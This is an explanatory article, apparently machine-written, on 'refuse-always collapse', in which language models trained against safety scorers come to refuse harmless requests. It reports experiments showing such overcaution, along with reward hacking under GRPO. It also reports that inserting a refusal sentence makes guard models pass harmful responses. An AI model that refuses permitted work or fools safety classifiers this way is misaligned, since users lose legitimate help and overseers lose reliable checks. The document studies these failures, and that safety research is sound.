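# Refuse-always collapse in language models trained or filtered by a safety scorer

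## What a safety scorer does and what refuse-always collapse is

Refuse-always collapse is a failure in which a language model comes to refuse nearly every request, including harmless ones. It can happen when developers use an automatic safety scorer to train the model or to choose among its answers. Refusing reliably avoids dangerous answers, so if the scorer rates refusals too highly, the model can end up refusing a request for a soup recipe as readily as a request for a bomb. Developers can miss the problem if they test only with dangerous requests, because the model gets a perfect score by refusing them all.

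A language model takes in a text, the prompt, and generates another, the response. It generates the response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability at each step to every token that could come next. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by trial and reward, the system being trained is called the policy. Here the policy is the language model being trained or filtered.

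A safety scorer is a second model that rates how safe a response is, either once the response is complete or while the policy is still writing it. It is also called an auditor, judge or guard model. Qwen3Guard (Qwen, 2025), a family of scorers from Alibaba's language-model team, sorts content into safe, controversial and unsafe. The version that rates complete responses also separately classifies each one as a refusal or not.

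Some scorers are general-purpose language models working from written instructions. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) includes instructions under which the scorer must give 1 (safe) when a model declines a harmful request and 0 (unsafe) when it supplies any of the harmful content. These instructions are reasonable for harmful requests, their intended use, but they don't cover harmless ones, and a response can score 1 only by declining in some form. A builder who applied them to ordinary traffic would have a scorer with no criterion for a good, full answer.

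### Two uses of a score

The first use is as a reward in training. Suppose a company is building a homework assistant. During training, the assistant gets the prompt "How do I make a model volcano erupt?" and writes several responses. The scorer rates each one, and the training procedure makes responses like the highly rated ones more likely. After training, the company can run the assistant without the scorer, because the assistant has already learned to favor the kinds of responses the scorer rated highly.

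The second use comes later, when the policy is already answering users. A shop's chat assistant might draft four replies to a customer who asks whether two cleaning products are safe to mix. The scorer rates the drafts, and a selection rule uses the scores to choose which one the customer sees. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) formalizes this. Each candidate gets a learned safety score between 0 and 1 and a learned quality score, and the aim is to pick the highest-quality candidate that passes a safety threshold. If none passes, the procedure may abstain. The paper uses "safety hacking" for outputs that pass the learned safety check but are actually unsafe. Abstaining never counts as hacking, so a rule that abstained on every prompt would have a safety hacking rate of zero.

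Filtering can also happen while a response is being generated. Qwen built a streaming version of Qwen3Guard that rates each token as it appears, so a service can intervene before the harmful part reaches the user.

If a faulty scorer is used only as a filter, an operator can switch it off and restore the old policy within minutes, but a policy trained on the scorer's bad ratings keeps the behavior it learned after the scorer is removed.

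### Training on a reward

In reinforcement learning from a reward, the policy writes a response, receives a score, and is adjusted slightly to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, without being shown a correct answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual sequence, in which developers first train a model that can follow questions, then collect human preferences to train a reward model, then optimise the language model against the reward model's ratings. A safety scorer can supply the ratings in the last step. Lambert calls any such signal at best a proxy for the real objective, and optimising hard against a proxy tends to expose its errors.

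The customary brake is a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from its starting model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the resulting objective, here in slightly shortened notation:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

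In this formula, x is the prompt, y the response, r the score, π_θ the policy, π_ref the starting model, and β the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is large for responses that the starting model would seldom have written. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without the penalty, training can end in a narrow set of high-scoring responses that exploit errors in the reward model.

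Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), compares several responses to one prompt with each other. Each response i in a group of G gets an "advantage", its reward relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If four responses score 1, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 0.75, and training makes the first three more probable and the last one less probable. If every response in a group has the same score, none differs from the average, so the reward provides no training signal. For this reason, Qwen, which used a close relative of GRPO, left out training prompts whose eight sampled responses were all safe or all unsafe.

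### Refusals and the two refusal rates

A refusal declines a request without giving the substance asked for. Many refusals open with a refusal token such as "Sorry", but wording does not reliably identify them. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) also counts as refusals responses that look helpful but withhold the core information, and those that dwell on risks and never address the request.

In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model by reinforcement learning on harmful prompts alone, then asked it how to shoot a goal in football. The model called football a fun and valuable sport and invited questions about its rules and techniques, but didn't explain how to shoot a goal. A search for "sorry" or "I can't" would have counted this reply as an answer. Kim and colleagues also note that a policy can earn a high safety reward by giving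 unrelated remarks or blank responses. These aren't outright refusals, but they are just as useless to the person asking.

The harmful refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts that a policy refuses, ideally 100%. The benign refusal rate, or over-refusal, is the share of harmless prompts that it refuses, ideally 0%. The table gives the four possible outcomes, with the figures for a policy that refuses everything.

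| | Policy refuses | Policy answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful prompt** | Correct (100% of harmful prompts) | Error: harmful answer (0%) |
| **Harmless prompt** | Error: over-refusal (100% of harmless prompts) | Correct (0%) |

A test made only of harmful prompts covers only the top row. Safety tests often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer, and *AutoBencher* (2024) notes that on a safety dataset the rejection rate directly determines this figure. A program that returned the same apology to every prompt would score 0% attack success, the best possible result.

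Adding a few harmless prompts to a test set does little to reveal refuse-always collapse if all the results are averaged together. Qwen's test set for its training experiment held 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, so a policy that refused every prompt would be right on 2,000 of 2,210, or 90.5%. Error rates on harmful and harmless prompts therefore have to be reported separately, however a particular service weights the two kinds of error.

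### What counts as collapse

In refuse-always collapse, a policy refuses nearly every prompt, so both refusal rates approach 100% and the prompt has almost no influence on whether the policy refuses.

Qwen's experiment comes close to this. The team trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward of 1 when Qwen3Guard labelled both its reasoning and its final answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6% without extended reasoning, and from 6.5% to 95.2% when the model reasoned at length before answering. WildGuard, a scorer not used in the training, rated the trained model 100% safe in both modes.

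Qwen gives one refusal rate for each mode and does not split it by type of prompt. If this rate covers the whole test set, then even if the model refused all 2,000 harmful prompts, it must also have refused at least about 134 of the 210 benign ones (nearly two thirds) in the first mode and at least about half in the second. The same model still solved mathematics and programming problems about as well as before (19.5% on the AIME 2025 mathematics set, against 19.1% at the start), so the experiment shows a very strong tendency to refuse prompts like those in the safety test, but not refusal of everything. Qwen describes the risk of optimising for safety alone as a model that learns "to refuse all queries".

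Ordinary over-refusal is milder and far more common than refuse-always collapse. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as refusing a benign query that sounds harmful, such as a player asking how to kill someone in the mobile version of Call of Duty. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) measured over-refusal in models trained on toxic prompts paired with safe refusals. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B, resisted more than 90% of harmful prompts but also rejected more than 20% of prompts that only looked toxic. The paper attributes this to refusal spreading from toxic prompts to others that the model represents in a similar way, which can include even normal prompts.

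On that account, over-refusal and collapse differ in how far refusal has spread, and the definition of collapse sets no exact percentage. Plain prompts are the best way to tell them apart. An over-refusing policy refuses "How do I kill someone in COD Mobile?" but still provides a soup recipe, while a collapsed policy would refuse both. The football reply alone doesn't show which one occurred, because its prompt contains the word "shoot" and comes from XSTest, which includes safe questions with alarming words. However, Kim and colleagues report that the model refused harmless prompts as well as ambiguous ones.

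A deliberate ban also differs from refuse-always collapse, because the policy refuses inside the banned category and answers outside it, so its response still depends on the prompt. A bank may want its assistant to refuse all medical questions, even harmless ones, and a children's service may block all sexual content. An operator might base a ban on categories like Qwen3Guard's, which include personal data and copyright violation, and can also decide whether "controversial" content counts as safe.

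Anyone who measures the benign refusal rate has to remove banned topics from the harmless prompts first, or refusals that the ban requires will be counted as faults. The line between harmful and harmless also depends on policy. Qwen found that WildGuard agreed well with the labels in one public dataset, Aegis, but was far too strict by the labels in another, from OpenAI. A benign refusal rate therefore means little unless the reader knows who labelled the prompts and by what rules.

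### The name

"Refuse-always collapse" is a descriptive label, as the research literature has no standard name for the behaviour. In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) call it an "over-safety" collapse, meaning "refusing all queries", and add a term to their training reward to prevent it. Kim and colleagues treat it as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted. Qwen's phrase is "blanket refusals".

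The shorter phrase "refusal collapse" is best avoided because it can also mean the opposite fault, in which refusals disappear. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses "Onset Refusal Collapse" for a weakness it reports in reasoning models. After a harmful prompt, the internal signal associated with refusal drops sharply at the first token the model generates, and the model becomes more likely to give an unsafe answer.

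*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes a third sense of collapse, which concerns wording. After safety training, a model's responses to harmful instructions shrink to a small, nearly constant set of phrases and resemble one another much more than its responses to normal instructions do. A model can collapse in this sense and still answer every harmless prompt.

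## Why a small preference for refusals grows under training

A policy trained on a safety scorer can learn to refuse almost everything even if the scorer is only slightly wrong. Refusals get high safety scores on every prompt, so they can easily score slightly higher than good answers. Each training step makes the higher-scoring behaviour more common, so a small difference in score can become a very large increase in how often the policy refuses.

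### Refusing is never the less safe choice

A perfect harm classifier would give 1 to every harmless response and 0 to every harmful one. If someone asks how to sharpen a kitchen knife, a clear explanation scores 1, and so does "Sorry, I can't help with that", because the refusal contains nothing harmful. If someone asks how to get a knife past airport security, real instructions score 0 and the same refusal scores 1.

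Writing s(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, the refusal's position is:

$$s(x,\text{refusal}) = 1 \ \ge\ s(x,y)\quad\text{for every prompt } x \text{ and every response } y$$

In game theory terms, refusing is weakly dominant, meaning that it does at least as well as every alternative in all cases and better in some. A policy that refuses everything averages 1, the maximum, on any mixture of prompts.

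The safety classifier gives an average score of 1 both to a policy that refuses everything and to one that answers harmless requests and refuses only harmful ones, so any small disturbance in the scores can decide between them. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves that if two actions are equally good under one reward, an arbitrarily small change to that reward can make either action strictly better. The proof adds a tiny amount to the chosen action's long-run value, leaves the values of the tied actions unchanged, and derives the reward that would produce those values. A policy that always takes the best action then switches to the chosen one all at once. Xu's examples include a small bonus for correct formatting and a small penalty for length, but the result also applies to a tie between an answer and a refusal.

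Ordinary scoring errors can break the tie between safe answers and refusals. Suppose a scorer wrongly marks one good answer in 100 as unsafe and never marks a refusal as unsafe. On harmless prompts, answering then averages 0.99 and refusing averages 1, although the scorer has no rule that favours refusals. The policy's own mistakes have the same effect. If one in 100 attempts to answer a harmless question produces dangerous content, even a perfect classifier will give refusals a lead of 0.01. Ambiguous requests widen the gap. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) points out that many of them have both a harmful and a benign reading, and a refusal is safe under either.

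Safety scorers can also err by passing harmful responses. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. On human-labeled responses, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful ones and never confidently flagged a harmless one. A judge that errs this way should give refusals little extra advantage on harmless prompts.

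The dominance argument also assumes that the scorer counts only harmful content in the response. Refusing to help someone who has swallowed bleach could injure them, and a scorer that counted withheld help as harm would not give every refusal the top score.

### The refusal margin

The refusal margin is the scorer's rating of a refusal minus its rating of a substantive answer to the same prompt:

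$$m(x) = s(x,\text{refusal}) - s(x,\text{answer})$$

The following invented scores, for the two knife questions, serve as a running example.

| Prompt | Response | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (sharpening a knife) | Good answer | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Benign (sharpening a knife) | Refusal | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Harmful (airport security) | Compliance | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Harmful (airport security) | Refusal | 0.99 | 0.10 |

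On safety alone, the refusal margin is 0.79 on the harmful prompt, where it should be large, and 0.09 on the benign one. Even a reasonable scorer could produce the benign margin, because advice about sharpening a blade carries a little more risk than an apology. The calculations below leave out the helpfulness scores, which have no effect unless the builder includes them in the reward.

A much larger benign margin can come from either of two faults:

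- **Over-scored refusals.** The scorer adds a constant refusal bonus, b, to every refusal. With b = 0.5, the refusal scores 1.49 against 0.90 for the answer, and the margin is 0.59. (A score above 1 is possible if the scorer gives an open-ended rating instead of a probability.)
- **Under-scored answers.** The scorer rates the refusal correctly at 0.99 but gives the good answer only 0.40. The margin is again 0.59.

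Training on safety scores compares responses to the same prompt, so this policy is pushed equally strongly towards refusing whether the scorer adds a bonus to refusals or under-rates benign answers. The difference matters when correcting the scorer. Subtracting 0.5 from every refusal exactly cancels the bonus. If the scorer instead under-rates benign answers, the same correction would bring the benign margin back to 0.09, but it would also cut the margin on the harmful prompt from 0.79 to 0.29, weakening the incentive to refuse there.

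The two faults also differ in how much the policy can gain by rewording its answers. A refusal bonus applies on every topic, and a reworded answer still has to score high enough to make up for it. Under-scoring may affect only answers that contain certain words, such as "blade". The policy might then learn to avoid those words, which would make its answers odd but more useful than a refusal.

A test made only of harmful prompts would miss both faults. The harmful margin is 1.29 with the bonus and 0.79 with under-scored benign answers, and both lead to correct refusals.

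### From a margin to a refusal rate

With a KL penalty in place, the refusal rate that a given margin leads to can be worked out exactly. For a single prompt, the KL-penalised objective given earlier becomes:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Now define a policy π* that multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β), with a constant Z that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

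$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Rearranging this definition gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting that into the objective leaves:

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The term β log Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies match. The best policy is therefore π* itself. Dividing its probability of refusing by its probability of answering removes Z:

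$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{refusal})}{\pi^*(\text{answer})}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{refusal})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{answer})}\times e^{m/\beta}$$

Training multiplies the odds of refusing by exp(m/β), where m is the scorer's margin in favor of refusals and β is the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is weak, even a small margin greatly increases the odds.

Suppose the starting policy refuses the knife-sharpening question 2% of the time, which is odds of 2 to 98. With β = 0.1 and the ordinary margin of 0.09, the multiplier on those odds is exp(0.9), about 2.46, and the refusal rate rises to about 4.8%. Adding the refusal bonus of 0.5 brings the margin to 0.59 and the multiplier to exp(5.9), about 365, and the refusal rate rises to about 88%.

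The next table gives the results for other penalties, always from a starting rate of 2%.

| Strength of penalty (β) | Margin 0.02 | Margin 0.09 | Margin 0.59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.2% | 3.6% |
| 0.1 | 2.4% | 4.8% | 88% |
| 0.01 | 13% | 99.4% | Over 99.99% |

With β = 0.01, the policy refuses nearly every time at a margin of 0.09, even though a reasonable scorer produced that margin. The largest safe refusal margin also depends on the penalty, so there is no universal threshold.

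The final refusal rate also depends on the starting rate, so it is riskier to start from a model that already over-refuses. With β = 0.1 and a margin of 0.59, a policy that starts by refusing 0.1% of the time ends at about 27%, while one that starts at 10% ends at about 98%.

Xu describes the KL penalty as a tie-breaker that favours the policy closest to the starting model. This matches the formula, in which a margin of zero gives a multiplier of 1 and leaves the refusal rate at 2%. The penalty also makes the refusal rate rise continuously with the margin instead of switching suddenly, though the rise can be steep. The rate climbs from 10% to 90% as the margin increases by 0.44 when β = 0.1, or by 0.044 when β = 0.01.

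Many reward models learn from pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one, and their scores aren't limited to a scale from 0 to 1. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard version, in which the difference between two scores gives the log-odds that people prefer one response to the other. If the model estimates that 60% of people would prefer the refusal, the refusal's score is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. At β = 0.1, the formula raises the 1.5-to-1 odds to the tenth power, which multiplies the policy's odds of refusing by about 58, so this fairly mild preference may raise a refusal rate of 2% to about 54%.

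These figures treat every answer as having the same score. Real answers vary, and the formula gives more weight to those with higher scores. If half the answers to the knife question score 0.90 and half score 0.98, the refusal rate at β = 0.1 reaches about 3.0%, compared with 4.8% when they all score 0.90. The figures also describe where training would settle if it ran to completion and could adjust each prompt separately. Actual runs usually stop earlier, and a change learned on one prompt affects others.

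### What GRPO does with a small margin

A small score margin would otherwise limit how strongly training favors refusals, but GRPO weakens that limit. It divides each response's lead over the group average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. When the scores barely differ, the divisor is very small, so even a small lead can have a large effect on training.

Suppose the policy writes eight responses to the knife-sharpening question, seven of them answers with equal scores and one a refusal that scores higher by a gap g. The group average lies g/8 above the answers, so the refusal is 7g/8 above the average. The standard deviation is √7·g/8. The refusal's advantage is therefore:

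$$A_{\text{refusal}}=\frac{7g/8}{\sqrt{7}\,g/8}=\sqrt{7}\approx 2.65$$

The gap cancels out, so in a group like this only the direction of the scorer's error affects the advantages. The lone refusal gets an advantage of 2.65 whether it leads by 0.02 or 0.5, and each answer gets about −0.38. (Some software uses a slightly different formula for the standard deviation, which gives 2.47, again for any gap.) If the answers lead instead, even by 0.02, the refusal gets −2.65.

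Here are the advantages for other numbers of refusals, still assuming that all refusals share one score and all answers share a lower one.

| Refusals among eight responses | Advantage of each refusal | Advantage of each answer | Total for the refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 3.46 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 3.46 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |
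| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

If the policy refuses 2% of the time, about 15% of its groups contain at least one refusal, and only those groups can teach it to refuse more. As refusals become more common, more groups contain both refusals and other responses, and the total push toward refusal in each group rises until half the responses are refusals. The refusal rate should therefore grow slowly at first and then faster.

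Varied answers weaken the effect here too. If the seven answers score 0.70, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.98, a refusal at 0.99 gets an advantage of 1.01, only slightly more than the 0.91 of the best answer. With the bonus of 0.5, the refusal scores 1.49 and its advantage rises to 2.42. The size of the margin matters again when the answers' scores differ from one another. Coarse scorers offer the least protection because they give many answers exactly the same score.

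To guard against this problem, Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability in GRPO-based LLM Unlearning*, rounded some of the scores they used in rewards. These scores were a classifier's estimates of how likely a text was to be a refusal, and they were rounded to two decimal places because, the paper explains, very small fluctuations could otherwise create unintended advantages. Rounding turns 0.991 and 0.993 into the same score. It can't remove a steady lead of 0.02, and it can enlarge a tiny difference that falls across a rounding boundary, since 0.994 becomes 0.99 and 0.996 becomes 1.00.

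Their software also added 0.0001 to the standard deviation before dividing, to avoid dividing by zero. This hardly changes the example above, where a lead of 0.02 still gives an advantage of 2.61. Even a lead of 0.001 gives 2.03.

#### When every response is a refusal

When all eight responses in a group are refusals with the same score, every advantage is zero, so the reward does not push the policy back toward answering. Correcting the scorer mid-run does not change this, because the corrected scorer can reward a good answer only when the policy writes one. About 8% of groups contain an answer at a refusal rate of 99%, and fewer than 1% do at 99.9%.

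The KL penalty still pulls the policy towards the starting model when all the advantages are zero, because it is a separate term in the loss that Balbastre and colleagues used. How far it can pull depends on what happens when an answer reappears. With a faulty scorer, a lone answer among seven refusals gets an advantage of −2.65, so training lowers its probability again.

A simplified calculation suggests that a penalty that looks adequate for raw scores may be far too weak for GRPO's rescaled ones. It treats each response as a single choice between answering and refusing, and assumes that all answers score equally. Near full refusal, the reward and the penalty balance where the log-odds of refusing have risen by √7/β. The KL formula gives the same increase only for a margin of 2.65, but under GRPO it occurs however small the real margin is. With β = 0.1 and a starting refusal rate of 2%,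 the policy would answer less than once in a billion attempts. No real run would reach that figure, and varied answers would change it.

### Paying for refusals directly

Balbastre and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to testing a pure refusal bonus. They studied unlearning, which means training a model to stop revealing what it knows about something, in this case one of ten famous people, including Bruce Lee and Karl Marx. They trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes with GRPO, using eight responses per prompt, β = 0.04 and at most 150 training steps. One reward, R4-Refusal, consisted only of a classifier's estimate of whether a response was a refusal. They included it for contrast, because they wanted a model that discusses the wider topic without giving away facts about the person.

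Another reward, R0-Lex, is closer to a safety scorer. It gave 1 to a response that contained none of a list of forbidden terms about the person and 0 to any other response. It gave no extra reward for refusing, so a refusal and a useful answer about the wider topic both scored 1 if they avoided the listed terms. This is the same tie as in the dominance argument.

The team first gave the models a short warm-up on answers about neighbouring topics. After training, a separate model judged the responses to 60 held-out prompts for each person. The table gives the median share of responses that the judge model labelled as refusing or avoiding the topic.

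| Model size (parameters) | Original model | After warm-up | After R4-Refusal | After R0-Lex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0% | 40.0% | 100% | 98.3% |
| 1.5 billion | 0% | 10.0% | 100% | 99.2% |
| 3 billion | 0% | 8.3% | 100% | 73.3% |
| 7 billion | 0% | 0% | 95.0% | 18.3% |

R4-Refusal rewards any response that the classifier labels a refusal. After training with it, models of every size that had originally answered almost every question refused or avoided nearly all of them. A few of the largest model's responses satisfied the classifier without refusing. For example, when asked about Marlon Brando's influence on acting, it replied, "This method is transformative."

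The results for R0-Lex are more relevant to safety scorers. The two smaller models ended in almost complete refusal or avoidance, even though the reward gave useful broad answers the same top score. The largest model mostly didn't, and nearly 96% of its responses contained useful information on the broader topic, though half of them also leaked facts about the person. Dominance can therefore be enough to produce near-total refusal on the training topic, but it doesn't guarantee it, because the outcome also depends on what the model tends to write at the start of training.

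The runs without a warm-up support that reading. Under R4-Refusal, the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter models learned to refuse without a warm-up, but the study reports no run in which either of the two larger models did. Balbastre and colleagues suggest that the larger models answered directly so often that the responses in a group differed too little for GRPO to have much to compare. If a policy almost never refuses a benign prompt, even a very large refusal margin may have no effect for a long time.

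R4-Refusal is an extreme case. A clear refusal scored close to 1 and an ordinary answer close to 0, so the margin was near its maximum on every training prompt, and the reward contained no information about harm. The experiment shows that GRPO will follow a refusal bonus of that size, but it can't show how small a bonus would be enough or how often real safety scorers have one. Each person and setting also had only one run, and the judge's label covers generic policy talk and changes of subject as well as plain refusals.

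After R4-Refusal training, the largest model didn't refuse everything. Its score on questions about related subjects barely changed, and it answered general trivia about as well as the warmed-up model. By the definition used here, this was heavy refusal within one topic, not refuse-always collapse. The 3-billion-parameter model's score on related subjects fell by 0.129, the largest drop among the four rewards at that size.

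### Over-caution under a general reward model

Some reward models learn from human preferences of every kind, including preferences for helpful answers. Miao and colleagues list overly cautious responses among the faults that appear when training optimizes too strongly for such a model's score, along with needless repetition and answers that copy a good style without the content. They say the policy typically improves at first, while the reward model and human judgement agree, and later gets worse as it exploits the reward model's errors.

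Reward models can learn to reward features that often accompany good responses but don't make them good. Length is the best-known example. Cautious wording could be another if raters often preferred a polite refusal to a harmful answer, and the reward model then learned to score caution higher on every prompt.

These cases show that a policy can become too cautious even when nobody designed the reward model to prioritize safety. They are weaker evidence about refusals, because an overcautious response may still answer the question with added warnings, and a general reward model combines so many preferences that the role of refusals is hard to isolate. They also don't establish how a dedicated safety scorer would behave.

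### Refusals that spread from harmful prompts

Runs with actual safety scorers point to another route, in which a policy learns to refuse harmful prompts, as it should, and then refuses harmless ones too. In Qwen's safety-only experiment, every training prompt came from the harmful categories of its dataset, so refusing never lowered the policy's reward during training. The reward was also 0 for responses that the guard model labelled "controversial", so a response had to avoid that middle category too, which a refusal could easily do. These conditions can explain the refusal rates above 95% without a faulty scorer.

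Adding harmless prompts doesn't always prevent this. Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. Harmful prompts made up 40% of the training set, and the rest were borderline or general. On harmful prompts, the reward was 1 minus Jev's estimated probability that the response was harmful. On the others, it was 1 minus Jev's estimated probability that the response was a refusal. The refusal margin on harmless prompts was therefore strongly negative, which should have reduced refusals.

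Llama's refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard, a test of harmless prompts that look harmful, fell from 28.7% to 25.6% in one run and 15.7% in the other. Qwen2.5's rate on the same test rose from 17.9% to 47.8% and 76.9%. Its refusal rate on the safe prompts of XSTest rose much less, from 8.4% to 10.0% and 20.8%. Qwen2.5 therefore severely over-refused borderline prompts but had not collapsed, since it still answered most of the safe ones.

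The formulas above can't produce this result, because they treat each prompt separately and in them a negative margin always lowers the refusal rate. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Refusal probably spread to similar prompts, as *Discern Truth from Falsehood* described, strongly enough to outweigh the penalty for refusing. Because results differed between the two models, and between two runs of the same model, a builder can't predict the benign refusal rate from the scorer's margin alone.

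The same study offers some evidence about under-scored answers. In one variant, Lee and colleagues sent responses to harmful prompts that Jev was unsure about to a second judge, gpt-4o-mini. In a sample checked by people, that judge had flagged 58.1% of the harmless responses in the uncertain range. Llama trained with the second judge refused 49.7% and 39.3% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts, compared with 25.6% and 15.7% without it, as one would expect if harmless answers were losing reward. Qwen2.5 showed no consistent effect, with 74.3% in one run and 17.7% in the other, so the link between false alarms and refusals is plausible but not settled.

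## Where over-scoring comes from and how to test a scorer for it

A large refusal margin usually comes from the scorer's training data. In typical data, nearly every refusal of a harmful request is labeled "safe", so a scorer can learn to detect refusals instead of harm. Other gaps in the data make it rate good answers too low, which also widens the margin. Developers can check for both faults before training a policy by having the scorer rate several responses to the same prompt and comparing the ratings.

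### How developers make the training data

A scorer that rates responses has to learn from both safe and unsafe responses to harmful prompts. A safety-trained model refuses most harmful requests, so developers usually use it for the safe responses and a model without that training for the unsafe ones. Qwen, for instance, used a base model (one that has not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse) to write unsafe responses for Qwen3Guard. The two groups then differ in refusal as well as harm, because most of the safe responses decline and most of the unsafe ones comply.

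To balance the training data for *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) sent each prompt to a group of models with an added instruction either to refuse or to comply, and kept a pair of responses, one refusing and one complying. The training set, part of a collection called WildGuardMix, has such pairs for 10,551 harmful prompts and 7,270 benign ones.

Matching the pairs didn't separate refusal from safety. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) counted the labels on responses to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix and GR-Train. GR-Train is the training data for GuardReasoner, a scorer that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

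| Response to a harmful prompt | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, labelled unharmful | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Other response, labelled unharmful | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Other response, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

All 10,651 refusals in WildGuardMix are labelled unharmful, and only 114 of the 19,750 in GR-Train are labelled harmful. These labels may well be correct, since a plain refusal contains nothing harmful. But a scorer that ignored harm and called every refusal safe and everything else harmful would agree with 89.2% of the labels in WildGuardMix and 93.2% in GR-Train.

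Refusals are also easier to recognise than harm. Three people labelled each item in WildGuard's test set, and Rao and colleagues measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.72 on whether a response refused and 0.50 on whether it was harmful. GPT-4, which checked the training labels, matched the human verdict on 95% of refusal labels in a sample but on 82% of labels for harmful responses. A scorer trained on such data therefore has more reliable labels for refusal than for harm.

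### The refusal-cue study

Feng and colleagues tested whether scorers had learned this shortcut. They took responses labeled harmful, inserted one short sentence without changing anything else, and checked whether the scorer's verdict switched from harmful to unharmful. They used one set of three sentences that expressed a refusal and a control set of three that did not, including one irrelevant fact. For each set, a response counted as flipped if at least one of the three sentences changed the verdict.

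The table gives the share of the 282 harmful responses in WildGuard's test set that flipped when the sentence came first.

| Scorer | Training data | Refusal sentences | Control sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.71% | 4.98% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Undisclosed | 18.09% | 4.61% |
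| Llama Guard 3 8B | Undisclosed | 6.38% | 4.26% |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | Undisclosed | 8.87% | 4.96% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Undisclosed | 6.03% | 3.90% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.93% | 3.55% |

The figure for WildGuard understates the effect because the 282 include harmful responses that it had already missed. WildGuard caught 67.38% of the 282 before the refusal sentences were inserted, and the insertion reversed more than half of those correct verdicts.

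More complete refusals had more effect. A bare apology flipped WildGuard's verdict on 7.12% of responses, and the same apology followed by a full refusal flipped it on 37.72%. Position mattered less. On a second test set, from Aegis2, WildGuard's flip rate was 54.82% with the sentence at the start and 59.39% with it at the end, after the harmful content.

Feng and colleagues compared a small and a large version of each of three scorers on two test sets and in three positions. The small version was generally worse, with a rate 6 to 7.5 percentage points higher on average, but the order reversed in two of the 18 comparisons.

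#### Why the Aegis2 scorers did better

The last two scorers in the table reacted hardly more to a refusal sentence than to a control sentence, so most of their roughly 5% may come from adding any text at all. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia built the data. The first responses came from Mistral-7B, an early model that complied with many harmful requests, which left too few safe responses to such prompts. The team therefore had Gemma-2-27B write 5,200 more safe responses. Some refuse directly, while others offer different help, explain possible consequences, give educational background or steer the conversation somewhere safer. A scorer trained on these examples learns from many safe responses that don't read like a standard apology.

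Feng and colleagues call the low rates consistent with this explanation. The evidence doesn't support a stronger claim, because the nine scorers also differ in their underlying models and training methods. The 5,200 added responses are also all safe. A scorer can learn from them that a response can be safe without a refusal, but they include no harmful responses that contain one. Training the same model with and without the added responses and repeating the insertion test would show how much they contribute.

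#### Removing the shortcut without retraining

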